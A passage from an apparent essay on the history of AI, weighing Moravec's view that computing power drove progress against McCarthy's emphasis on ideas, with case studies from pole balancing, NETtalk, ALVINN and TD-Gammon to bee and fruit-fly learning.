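| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990, he wrote, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

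The line was not as flat as Moravec drew it. By McCallum's ratings, the VAX was fifteen times as fast as the IBM 7090 of twenty years earlier. Moravec also wrote in 1976 that sharing a PDP-10 cut the power available to each user by a factor of ten. A researcher who moved from a shared machine to a private workstation in the 1980s therefore gained considerable computing power, even if both computers had the same rating. Most of the thesis still holds, because a gain of fifteen or even a few hundred times is far smaller than one of 100,000.

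### Whether progress after 1990 proves Moravec right

Moravec drew his evidence for the effect of faster machines mainly from vision and robotics. In his account, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. In the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room, but by the late 1990s they were driving across the country. Programs for reading print, recognising speech and proving theorems improved in the same years.

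Methods and data changed along with computing power. One of Moravec's examples is Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits, far more than earlier programs had. It also used statistical tables learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Without the recordings or the statistical method, the faster hardware would have helped little. The timing of the advance alone cannot show how much the hardware, method and data each contributed.

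Computing power sometimes affected which methods people chose. The first good programs for reading printed text ran on machines of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared as machines passed 100 MIPS. Moravec's explanation is that larger programs weigh many possibilities using many adjustable numbers, which a learning procedure sets better than an overworked programmer. If he is right, faster machines produced part of what looks like an advance in ideas. Learning from examples was an old idea, used earlier in the perceptron and ADALINE.

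The theorem-proving program EQP provides clearer evidence. In 1996 it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine. That was possible, but few researchers would have tied up a computer for that long without knowing whether the run would succeed, and they could hardly have improved the program by trial and error.

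### Chess as Moravec's evidence

Chess comes closer to a controlled comparison, because chess programs got fast computers decades before most of AI did. Winning at chess was good publicity, so IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel lent machines or gave other support. In 1958 a chess program on an IBM 704 "played atrociously". In March 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open against expert players, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 256 special-purpose chips. Moravec credited the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful adjustment of the scoring, and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of lines of play a machine could examine.

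Deep Blue's result contradicts McCarthy's prediction, in his review of Lighthill, that master-level chess would take more than improvements to existing search methods. He wrote that a program would need to recognise the patterns that players call ideas, and probably to divide a position into smaller problems and combine the answers. Deep Blue did not form strategies this way. Its builders attributed its strength to stored games, scoring tuned with the help of grandmasters, and enough speed to look ahead an average of fourteen half-moves.

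The result does not carry over easily to other tasks. Chess has exact rules, and programmers knew from the start that looking further ahead would improve play, so they had a brute-force method that needed only faster machines. Vision had no such method, and neither did Go, although it is also a board game with exact rules. In 2007 McCarthy described Go programs as very bad players despite considerable effort, even though their programmers had access to the faster computers of the 1990s and 2000s. AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional in 2016, combined search and much faster hardware with neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

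### Objections to Moravec's 1998 paper

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer Moravec's argument was about. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, a funding agency could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the speed of that machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS.

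Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for supercomputers, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need such machines. Cheaper special-purpose machines had been disappointing. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the ordinary computer on his desk provided 20.

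Moravec answered the question about firing researchers with a simple model. A thousand researchers begin with 100-MIPS computers, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20. If 125 researchers each have eight times as much power, they succeed in year 17, and ten researchers with a hundred times as much succeed in year 14. The model assumes that AI arrives when the hardware is fast enough, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, other bottlenecks would appear. Both remarks bring his position closer to McCarthy's, because in them he treats the supply of discoveries as a separate limit.

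Hanson also objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields already considered short of computing power. Many researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. One such effort was Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to enter common-sense facts by hand. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy describes asking Cyc to plan a dinner. It produced a table and silverware, but not the fact that diners can share one table while each needs silverware. Moravec replied to Hanson that most human common sense is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge, so he no longer treated speed as the only shortage.

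Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which had achieved little even though its leaders had emphasised how many logical inferences per second their machines would perform. Duch thought that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec answered that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that a very small machine cannot reach human intelligence, but it does not show that a large one would. Moravec also did not foresee which methods would make the best use of faster machines. In the same exchange, he wrote that more specialised forms of learning and control seemed much better for robots than neural networks.

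### Whether any result could have refuted McCarthy

McCarthy had not changed his mind by 2007, when he wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He had long made the same point with a joke about how many geniuses the field needed. Moravec remembered the number as two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

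McCarthy's own laboratory used a PDP-1 in the 1960s to study Kalah, a game in which players move stones between pits. The group proved that the first player can force a win when each pit starts with three stones. Their programs indicated the same result for four, five and six stones, but McCarthy recalled that the computer was not powerful enough to prove it. The group had a working method but lacked the speed to finish. This does not contradict his view of intelligence, since a cleverer proof might have needed less computation.

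McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence is almost impossible to refute by experiment. Running a human-level program on a KL-10 would confirm it, but if programmers failed to write one, McCarthy could say that they had not found the right program. If they succeeded with a much faster machine, he could cite his view that whenever a computer uses a lot of computation to match a person, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. He applied this view to Deep Blue, complaining that chess programs substituted computation for understanding and that the field had behaved like geneticists who breed fruit flies for racing. Only a proof that human-level intelligence requires more operations than an old computer could perform would refute him, and nobody has one.

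Some of McCarthy's narrower claims were testable. In the 2007 interview he said that no learning program would learn about secrecy from experience. His example was two people planning a birthday present for a third, who must not find out what it is. Language models of the 2020s can explain why the two should not discuss the present in front of the third, and they learned this mostly from text, without anyone writing down a theory of secrecy. McCarthy could have objected that reading billions of sentences is not experience in his sense, or that it is a wasteful way to learn, but the models did learn a concept that he expected learning programs to miss.

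In lecture slides, McCarthy also asked whether "more of the same", such as another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed or bigger neural networks, would produce human-level AI. He answered no and thought fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. Neural networks have since become far larger, and the computation they use has grown by far more than a factor of 1,000, with results he did not expect from size alone. Their designers also changed the methods, so these results do not show that size would have been enough.

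The same uncertainty affects McCarthy's 1976 statement about a billion times the power. A billion PDP-10s, at Moravec's rating of 1 MIPS each, would execute 10¹⁵ instructions per second, and a single leading AI chip of the 2020s performs roughly that many operations per second. On such a chip, the reasoning programs of 1976 might search further with the same rules, but they would not become intelligent. In that sense McCarthy was right about the ideas his colleagues were using. But Paul Werbos had described backpropagation in his 1974 thesis. If that counts as an idea of 1976, at least one idea of the time became far more useful once people had the computing power to use it.

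### Albanie's reappraisal

Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* (2025) calls the view in Moravec's 1976 essay "the Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who now works on evaluating AI systems, had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a simpler system, trained with far more computation, made his approach obsolete. Moravec observed that AI performance improves at the pace that researchers get access to faster hardware, and Albanie considers this one of the most consequential sentences in the field's literature. He expects the much larger computers now under construction to bring further gains.

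*The compute theory of everything* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the essay at length and objects that computation is necessary but not sufficient. The post argues that the design of language models has limits that more computation alone will not fix, and it favours combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. This position is close to McCarthy's 1976 reply, which Albanie's account of the dispute leaves out.

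Albanie's experience is better evidence about 2021 than about 1976. It shows a simple method with more computation beating a more elaborate one, at a time when researchers already knew how to train large networks. Moravec's colleagues were not using a method for training large networks, and a faster PDP-10 would not have made them aware of Werbos's thesis.

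## Multilayer networks and learning controllers on small computers, 1968 to 1995

Moravec and McCarthy argued from the history of a field in which hardware, methods and data all changed together. Pole balancing is a simpler case, because the task stayed the same while researchers changed the method. A hinge attaches a pole to a small cart, and a program must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The program's only feedback is a failure signal when the pole tips past a set angle or the cart reaches the end of its track, so it isn't told whether a particular push was good.

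### Two ways to learn pole balancing

In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the idea behind MENACE's matchboxes to a simulated cart and pole. Their program, BOXES, divided the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn, into a few ranges each. Each of the 225 combinations of ranges was a box. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push to the left and after a push to the right, giving older results less weight. If the pole had lasted 40 and 60 more steps after left pushes but 30 after a right push, the program would push left the next time the system entered that box.

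BOXES could learn only after the pole fell. A good push counted against its box if a mistake in another box soon brought the pole down, and averaging this out took many attempts. Falls also became rarer as the program improved, so it received less feedback just when it needed to make finer corrections.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, divided the work between two neuron-like units. One chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure, so that a change in its prediction could serve as feedback while the pole was still up:

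signal = reward + γ × new prediction − old prediction

The reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. γ is slightly below 1, so distant failures count for less than near ones.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and a push takes the cart and pole from a dangerous box, where the critic predicts −0.6, to a safer one, where it predicts −0.2. The signal is 0 + 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.6 = 0.41. Because it is positive, the first unit becomes more likely to make that push again. With a step size of 0.5, the critic also raises its prediction for the first box from −0.6 to about −0.4, because that box has turned out to be less dangerous than predicted. If the pole had fallen instead, the signal would have been −1 + 0.6 = −0.4. Boxes visited a little earlier receive a smaller share of each correction.

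In simulation, this controller usually learned to keep the pole up for long periods within about 100 attempts. BOXES, tested with the same division into boxes, still dropped the pole much sooner after the same number of attempts. The newer controller needed little computation. It used 162 boxes with two adjustable numbers each, or 324 in total, and updating all of them 50 times a second takes roughly 80,000 operations per second. A slower computer could run the simulation slower than real time. Computers of 1968 could therefore have run the 1983 method, so progress on this task was limited by a lack of ideas rather than computing power.

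In both programs, people had chosen the division into boxes beforehand, which made the task much easier. Charles Anderson later replaced the boxes with a trained hidden layer, but learning then took many more attempts. *BOXES*, a web page from the University of New South Wales, describes a simpler version of the original program that keeps the boxes and needs fewer trials. The 1983 controller first balanced a physical pole in 1992, when Jervis and Fallside's *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* showed that it could improve in real time with a manageable amount of computation.

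The critic's rule is a form of temporal-difference learning, which grew out of Samuel's comparison of successive scores. Sutton argued in 1988 that this method needs less storage, spreads computation more evenly, and makes better use of experience than waiting for the final result.

### NETtalk

Within a year of the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, researchers were using the method on tasks much larger than exclusive-or. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained to turn letters into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. English spelling suits a learning program because it has both rules and exceptions. For example, the "a" in "gave" and "brave" is long, but the "a" in "have" is not.

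NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and chose a phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 outputs. Most of the outputs stood for features of the sound, such as whether it is voiced or where in the mouth the speaker makes it. The program compared the outputs with the code for each phoneme and picked the closest match. A commercial speech synthesiser, DECtalk, then turned the phonemes into sound.

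On a 1-MIPS VAX-11/780, a network of 10,000 weights could learn from about two letters per second. At six operations per weight for each letter, that is 120,000 operations per second, or about eight instructions per operation. At that speed, the full network of 18,629 weights would have needed about three days to make fifty passes through a text of 1,024 words, consistent with the "few days" that Sejnowski and Rosenberg report for training a network with a seven-letter window.

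Early in training, NETtalk's output sounded like babble, with one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. Word boundaries then began to appear, and after ten passes through the training data listeners could understand the speech. After 50 passes, NETtalk chose the right phoneme for 95 per cent of the letters. On 439 new words from the same speaker, it scored 78 per cent. These scores are for single sounds. If errors were independent, a score of 78 per cent would mean pronouncing about 29 per cent of five-sound words without a mistake.

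In a second series of experiments, Sejnowski and Rosenberg used the 1,000 most common English words to measure what the hidden layer added. The network levelled off at 82 per cent without hidden units and reached 98 per cent with 120 of them. Both figures are for words used in training, so they show how well the network could learn the irregularities of English, but not how much of the gain would carry over to new words. The network with 120 hidden units scored 77 per cent on a dictionary of 20,012 words. When they continued training it on the dictionary, it reached 85 per cent after one pass and 90 per cent after five.

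People had supplied the seven-letter window, the speech features and the alignment of every letter with its sound, including a special symbol for silent letters. Preparing the dictionary took about 250 hours. The network learned the correspondence between letters and sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that they could alter the weights considerably before performance suffered, and concluded that about four bits per weight were enough. The network therefore needed about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly two million for the dictionary.

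Slow hardware limited the size of NETtalk. Its builders chose a seven-letter window partly because they could train a network of that size in a few days. Widening the window to eleven letters raised the score on the common words from 95 to 97.5 per cent after 55 passes, but increased the number of weights by more than half. The hidden layer made a much larger difference than the extra letters.

### Shared weights in the postcode reader

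Pictures are harder than text, because a network that looks at every point separately has many more weights to learn and can easily memorise its examples. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories addressed this problem in a network that read handwritten digits from US postcodes. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes how they built facts about the task into the network's connections.

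Most importantly, a useful detail, such as the end of a stroke, looks much the same wherever it appears. The network received a picture of 16 by 16 points, and its first hidden layer had 12 groups of 64 units. Each unit took input from a patch of 5 by 5 points, and all the units in a group used the same 25 weights on different patches. In effect, each group detected one feature anywhere in the picture. Sharing weights cut the number of separate input weights in this layer from 19,200 to 300.

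A second layer detected combinations of these features in the same way. Two ordinary layers, with 30 and 10 units, then identified the digit in the picture. The network had about 64,700 connections, including one constant for each unit, but only 9,760 adjustable numbers.

Training consisted of 23 passes through 7,291 digits and took three days on a Sun-4/260, a workstation rated at about 10 MIPS. At six operations per connection, the training required 65 billion operations, about twice as many as NETtalk's 50 passes. In 2022 a programmer repeated the training on a laptop in about 90 seconds. The network misread about 5 per cent of some 2,000 digits it had not seen, compared with roughly 1 per cent or less of the training digits. It could also reject doubtful cases, identified by two or more outputs being active at once.

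LeCun's group argued in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) that a network generalises well only if its design contains some prior knowledge of the problem, and that designers should minimise the number of adjustable weights without reducing the network's computing power too much. Sharing weights does this without specifying which features to detect. Rosenblatt had left the first layer of the Mark I Perceptron to a random program, and SRI's engineers had designed their edge detectors by hand. LeCun's network learned its own detectors, but its wiring applied each one across the whole image.

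Before the postcode reader's network processed a digit, a separate system located the postcode on the envelope and split it into single digits, which was itself difficult, and another step scaled each digit to a standard size. The 5 per cent error rate therefore applies to isolated digits. If errors were independent, a reader with that rate would get all five digits of a postcode right only 77 per cent of the time, unless it set aside doubtful cases for a person to check.

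### ALVINN, a network that learned to steer

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau trained a network to keep a van on the road. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which had about 36,700 weights. Its 1,217 inputs, which included a video image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder, fed 29 hidden units. Of its 46 outputs, 45 represented steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right.

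The network needed many photographs to learn to steer, and collecting enough in different conditions would have been difficult. Pomerleau therefore wrote a program that drew artificial roads, with realistic noise and lighting, and worked out the right steering direction for each. At such low resolution the pictures were hard to tell from real ones. After 40 passes through 1,200 artificial roads, the network came within two steering positions of the correct answer on about 90 per cent of new artificial pictures. It then drove the van 400 metres along a wooded path at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

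The network drove at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. A conventional vision program had recently driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice that speed, but it used Warp, a specialised parallel computer in the van, while the network ran on one of the van's ordinary Sun computers. The network's clearest advantage was that it took less time to build. Once Pomerleau had the road generator, backpropagation produced a working driver in half an hour on Warp, whereas his colleagues had spent many months designing and adjusting their program.

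The network learned its feature detectors from the training pictures, without Pomerleau programming them. The hidden units responded to whole roads in particular positions when all the artificial roads had the same width, and to a single edge when the widths varied.

The artificial pictures also caused most of the problems. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a Sun-4 needed about six hours to draw the 1,200 roads, eight times as long as Warp needed to train the network on them. A network trained on gently curving roads performed poorly at a sharp bend. More complicated roads would have required a much more complicated picture generator.

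Pomerleau's later scheme avoided the generator by having the network learn from a human driver. The network trained on camera pictures, with the driver's steering as the correct answer. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. A long straight stretch also fills the training data with nearly identical pictures, so the network forgets how to turn.

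To solve the first problem, the program made seven copies of each picture shifted to the left and seven shifted to the right, as if the van had strayed from the centre, and adjusted the steering answer for each copy to match. With the original, this gave 15 pictures. To solve the second, it kept a store of 200 pictures. Each time 15 new ones arrived, it discarded the ten that the network handled best and five chosen at random. The random choices gradually removed any pictures taken while the driver was steering badly.

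The network was much smaller, with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, or about 5,000 weights. It learned to drive a road after about 50 passes through the changing store, which took five minutes on a Sun-4 while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. It could then process 25 pictures a second and drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

At six operations per weight, the first version took about 11 billion operations to train and the later one about 300 million. The later network drove better on real roads with about a thirty-fifth of the training computation. This is not a pure compute-equivalent gain, because the later version learned one road at a time and the earlier one also had to handle a second sensor. But most of the improvement came from better training data, which came from an idea about how to reuse each picture.

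ALVINN's abilities were still narrow. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the vehicle reached a difficult intersection. At a fork, the first version could produce two conflicting steering directions and alternate between them. Ernst Dickmanns's system in Germany was faster, driving at up to 60 miles per hour on the autobahn, but it was restricted to one kind of road. It used specially designed hardware and tracked painted lines and other features chosen by its programmers.

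### A six-legged robot that learned to walk

In 1990 Pattie Maes and Rodney Brooks at MIT used far smaller computers to teach a six-legged robot, Genghis, to walk. The robot carried four 8-bit microprocessors, each probably slower than 1 MIPS. Touch sensors under its body gave negative feedback when the body hit the ground, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward.

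The programmers supplied the movements, such as lifting a leg, swinging it forward and putting it down, and the robot had to learn when to make each one. For every movement, the program counted how often good or bad feedback came when the movement was active and when it was not. If the results were unreliable, the program tested whether they depended on some condition, such as whether another leg was in the air. When it found one that mattered, it made the movement wait for that condition.

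Within minutes, Genghis learned to walk as many insects do, with three legs on the ground while the other three swing forward. No part of the program planned the gait as a whole. The learning needed little computation because there were few movements, and each had only a handful of yes-or-no conditions to test. The feedback also came almost at once. If the robot had received it a minute after walking the wrong way, the program would have had to work out which earlier action caused the error, as the pole balancer did.

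### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined the two main methods of the 1980s, backpropagation and temporal-difference learning, in the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Samuel's search methods are of little use in backgammon because each roll of the dice can come out 21 ways, with about 20 legal moves for each, so looking ahead a single turn means considering several hundred positions. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, a backgammon program has to rely on evaluating positions well.

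TD-Gammon's network took a position as input and estimated each side's chances of winning. To choose a move, the program scored every position it could legally reach and picked the best. It played both sides, starting with random weights, and after each move it changed every weight by this rule:

change = α × (next estimate − current estimate) × (slope now + λ × slope one move ago + λ² × slope two moves ago + …)

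Backpropagation calculates each slope, which measures how much the estimate would change if the weight were slightly larger. α is the step size, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of each correction reaches earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Suppose α is 0.1, λ is 0.7, and White's estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 on the second move of a game. For one weight, the slope is 0.2 at the current position and was 0.1 at the previous one. The weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 × (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.0027. This change is tiny, but a game has 50 or 60 moves and training took many thousands of games.

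In the first experiments, the network's only inputs were the number of pieces each side had at each point on the board. The largest version had 198 inputs, 40 hidden units and four outputs, or about 8,100 weights. It trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM RS/6000 workstation. Training took roughly 5 trillion operations, including the scoring of about 20 moves per turn. That is a quarter of the figure in the online estimate for 1960s core memory. A VAX running at NETtalk's speed would have needed more than a year.

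Tesauro had expected little from starting with random play, since two random players can take thousands of moves to finish a game. But the network learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own within a few thousand games, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. It won 66 per cent of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program. A similar network, trained on more than 15,000 positions with moves chosen by a human expert, won 59 per cent. Tesauro concluded that the network's hidden units had apparently learned useful features on their own, which Samuel's program could never do.

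For the program that challenged leading players, Tesauro added inputs that he had designed by hand for an earlier program, Neurogammon, to represent ideas experts use, such as the strength of a blockade. These inputs raised the self-taught network from about the level of Neurogammon, a strong intermediate player, to well above that of any previous backgammon program.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points | Points per game |
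|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Leading players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had much more training and also gained a short search, so learning was not the only source of improvement between versions. The samples are also small. Even if every game had been worth one point, luck alone would typically have moved a 40-game total by about six points either way. Stronger evidence comes from a change in how experts played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon chose a different move, and after thousands of simulated games confirmed that this move was better, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

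Backgammon was unusually well suited to this method. The dice lead a self-taught player into positions it would never choose, and they guarantee that even random players eventually finish a game. Small changes in a position usually change the chance of winning only slightly, which makes the estimates easier to learn. Tesauro found that a simple weighted sum of the pieces' positions already plays better than a typical human beginner, which gave the network a good start.

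Go offers none of these advantages. According to *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, a network without any special structure needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. Building suitable structure into the network made learning far more efficient, as weight sharing had for digit recognition. With a harder game and a design that did not fit it, the unstructured network gained much less skill than TD-Gammon from three times as many games.

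### The DARPA study's comparison with animals

While these systems were in development, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) reviewed the field. Its 1988 *Neural Network Study* compared animal nervous systems with simulators, the computers and circuit boards on which researchers ran their networks. It compared them by how many connections each could store and how many it could process per second. On these measures, the simulators of the day fell roughly between the leech and the fly, well short of the bee.

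How Warp compares with an insect brain depends on how often each connection is assumed to be used. Pomerleau and colleagues had reached 17 million connections per second on Warp. At 0.3 spikes per second, the 54.5 to 130 million synapses in an adult fruit fly's brain carry 16 to 39 million signals a second, so Warp roughly matched the low estimate. A honeybee's billion synapses carry about 300 million signals a second, 18 times as many as Warp could handle. But a simulator normally recalculates every connection in each cycle, whether or not a signal has arrived. At 100 cycles a second, Warp could have handled only 170,000 connections, less than a third of the number of synapses in a fruit fly larva.

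None of the networks in this section came close to using even that smaller allowance. The table shows how long a honeybee's nervous system would take to perform as many operations as each network used for learning, based on the middle estimate of 13 billion FLOP/s.

| System | Weights | Training operations | Honeybee equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, 1,024-word text | 18,629 | 30 billion | 2 seconds |
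| Postcode reader | 9,760 | 65 billion | 5 seconds |
| ALVINN, artificial roads | about 36,700 | 11 billion | 0.8 seconds |
| ALVINN, learning from a driver | about 5,000 | 300 million | 0.02 seconds |
| TD-Gammon, no hand-made features | about 8,100 | 5 trillion | 6 minutes |

A fruit fly larva has 15 times as many synapses as the largest of these networks had weights. The comparison shows how little computation was enough once researchers had a suitable method, a narrow task and a supply of examples. It does not mean that a bee could learn backgammon in six minutes. On the same scale, Samuel's ten hours of checkers come to about a tenth of a second, which is still more computation than was used by the network that learned from a human driver to steer a van.

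### Hinton's four reasons for the limits of 1980s networks

Neural networks again fell out of favour with many researchers in the 1990s because they did not yet do as well on larger problems. In talks in the 2010s, Geoffrey Hinton blamed labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, computers that were millions of times too slow, badly chosen starting weights, and the wrong type of unit.

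The type of unit matters most in networks with many layers. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer. After ten layers, these slopes alone reduce the signal to at most a millionth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Later networks mostly used a unit that outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 whenever it is active, so the signal can pass through without shrinking. This unit also takes less computation than a sigmoid, and 1980s computers could have run it.

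Starting weights have a similar effect. Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew theirs at random from −0.3 to 0.3, whatever the size of the network. In a deep network, weights that are too small make signals fade from layer to layer, while weights that are too large push sigmoids to the flat ends of their curve. The later remedy was to base the range on how many inputs each unit has, which takes one extra calculation before training. The networks of the 1980s mostly had one hidden layer and the postcode reader had three, so neither problem did them much harm, but both discouraged people from building deeper networks.

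Hinton's list therefore contains two missing ideas as well as shortages of computation and data. His factors of thousands and millions are recollections of scale, and nobody had measured the effect of each shortage by removing it alone. But the systems in this section support his inclusion of data. NETtalk's score on dictionary words rose from 77 to 85 per cent during its first pass through the dictionary. ALVINN improved most when Pomerleau found an easier way to get road pictures. TD-Gammon could generate as many games as its computer had time to play, because the rules of backgammon are enough to produce a complete game and its result, but nobody could produce handwriting or correctly labelled speech that way.

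Training on more data would also have required more computation. At the speed Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported, a VAX would have taken about 11 days to train a network with 120 hidden units on five passes through the 20,012-word dictionary, at about seven letters per word. Training the same network on a collection a thousand times larger would have taken 30 years.

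## What bees and flies learn with a comparable budget

The postcode reader trained on about as much computation as a honeybee performs in five seconds, but it learned only one task. A bee uses its nervous system to fly, find food and get home, and it can learn a simple new route to food in three or four visits. Biologists have also taught bees tasks that they would never meet outside a laboratory.

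### Matching pictures in a maze

In 2004 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University tested whether bees can match pictures by category. Their maze had three chambers in a row, and a bee entered by flying through a hole in a sample picture. From the second chamber it could see four more pictures on the far wall of the third chamber, each with a small tube in the middle. Only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water.

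The training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape, and one was always identical to the sample. Every ten minutes the experimenters changed the sample and shuffled the positions of the four pictures, so a bee could not succeed by returning to where it had last found sugar. Testing began on the third day, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. A bee guessing at random would have chosen correctly 25 per cent of the time.

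| Test | Visits | First landing on the right picture |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, identical match | 1,132 | 60% |
| New pictures, identical match | 1,180 | 61 to 62% |
| New pictures, match by category | 799 | about 60% |

In the category test, the sample might be the round flower from training, and the right choice was a different round flower in another colour. The bees had practised only exact matches, but they did as well as before.

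Zhang's team checked several simpler explanations. When all four pictures were identical and only one hid sugar, the bees chose at random, so they were not following the smell. They still succeeded when the four choices were grey copies of coloured samples. In a separate maze, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, choosing correctly 63 to 78 per cent of the time when chance was 50, so they could see the differences they were ignoring.

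The categories differed in simple ways, however. Every landscape had sky above a horizon, and the flowers in the round category shared that shape. The experimenters concluded that the bees probably combined several such features, and that this may be a more basic process than human categorisation. The sample was small, falling from about 20 bees to eight, and the bees kept receiving sugar for correct choices during the tests.

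Eleni Shor calculated that each picture covered only about 20 by 20 points of the bee's view, the same resolution as the Mark I Perceptron's sensor grid.

### Faces, symmetry and numbers

Other experiments made more striking headlines, but their results often have a simpler explanation. In 2005 Adrian Dyer, Christa Neumeyer and Lars Chittka trained bees to prefer a photograph of one person to a stylised drawing of a face. After roughly a hundred choices, the bees could also pick out that photograph from photographs of other people. Shor points out that the experimenters never used a second photograph of the same person, so a bee could have memorised one picture without recognising the person in it.

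Bees also learn to tell symmetrical patterns from asymmetrical ones with about 85 per cent accuracy. But bumblebees that have never seen a flower already prefer symmetry, so part of that skill may be innate.

The evidence that bees have a sense of number is harder to explain as memorisation. Science News Explores' *Brainy bees know two from three* describes how Zhang's group trained about 20 bees to enter a hole marked with two or three blue dots. Bees trained to look for three blue dots could later find three yellow stars or three purple blobs. The shape and colour had both changed, so the bees cannot have been looking for a remembered picture.

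### How a fly learns a smell

Biologists understand insect learning best in the fruit fly, especially how it learns smells. This learning depends on the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures, one on each side of the brain. The review *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports that when experimenters destroy these structures with chemicals, flies no longer learn to avoid a smell but still avoid the smells they dislike from birth.

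Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020), in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, traced the circuit connection by connection. On each side of the brain, learning a smell takes four steps:

1. About 150 neurons bring in signals from 51 smell channels, each of which starts from one type of receptor.
2. These neurons connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell takes an average of six inputs and fires only when several are active at once. Inhibition across the whole group keeps all but a small percentage silent.
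3. The Kenyon cells connect to a few output neurons, some of which make the fly approach a smell and others avoid it. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection in Drosophila* counts only 34 of them on each side.
4. A reward or punishment makes certain neurons release dopamine. This usually weakens the connections from whichever Kenyon cells have just been active.

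Suppose a smell activates 100 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, and each active cell adds one unit to the input of an output neuron that promotes approach (the numbers are invented). An electric shock then halves the strength of those connections. The next time the fly encounters the smell, the output neuron receives 50 units instead of 100, so the fly is less likely to approach.

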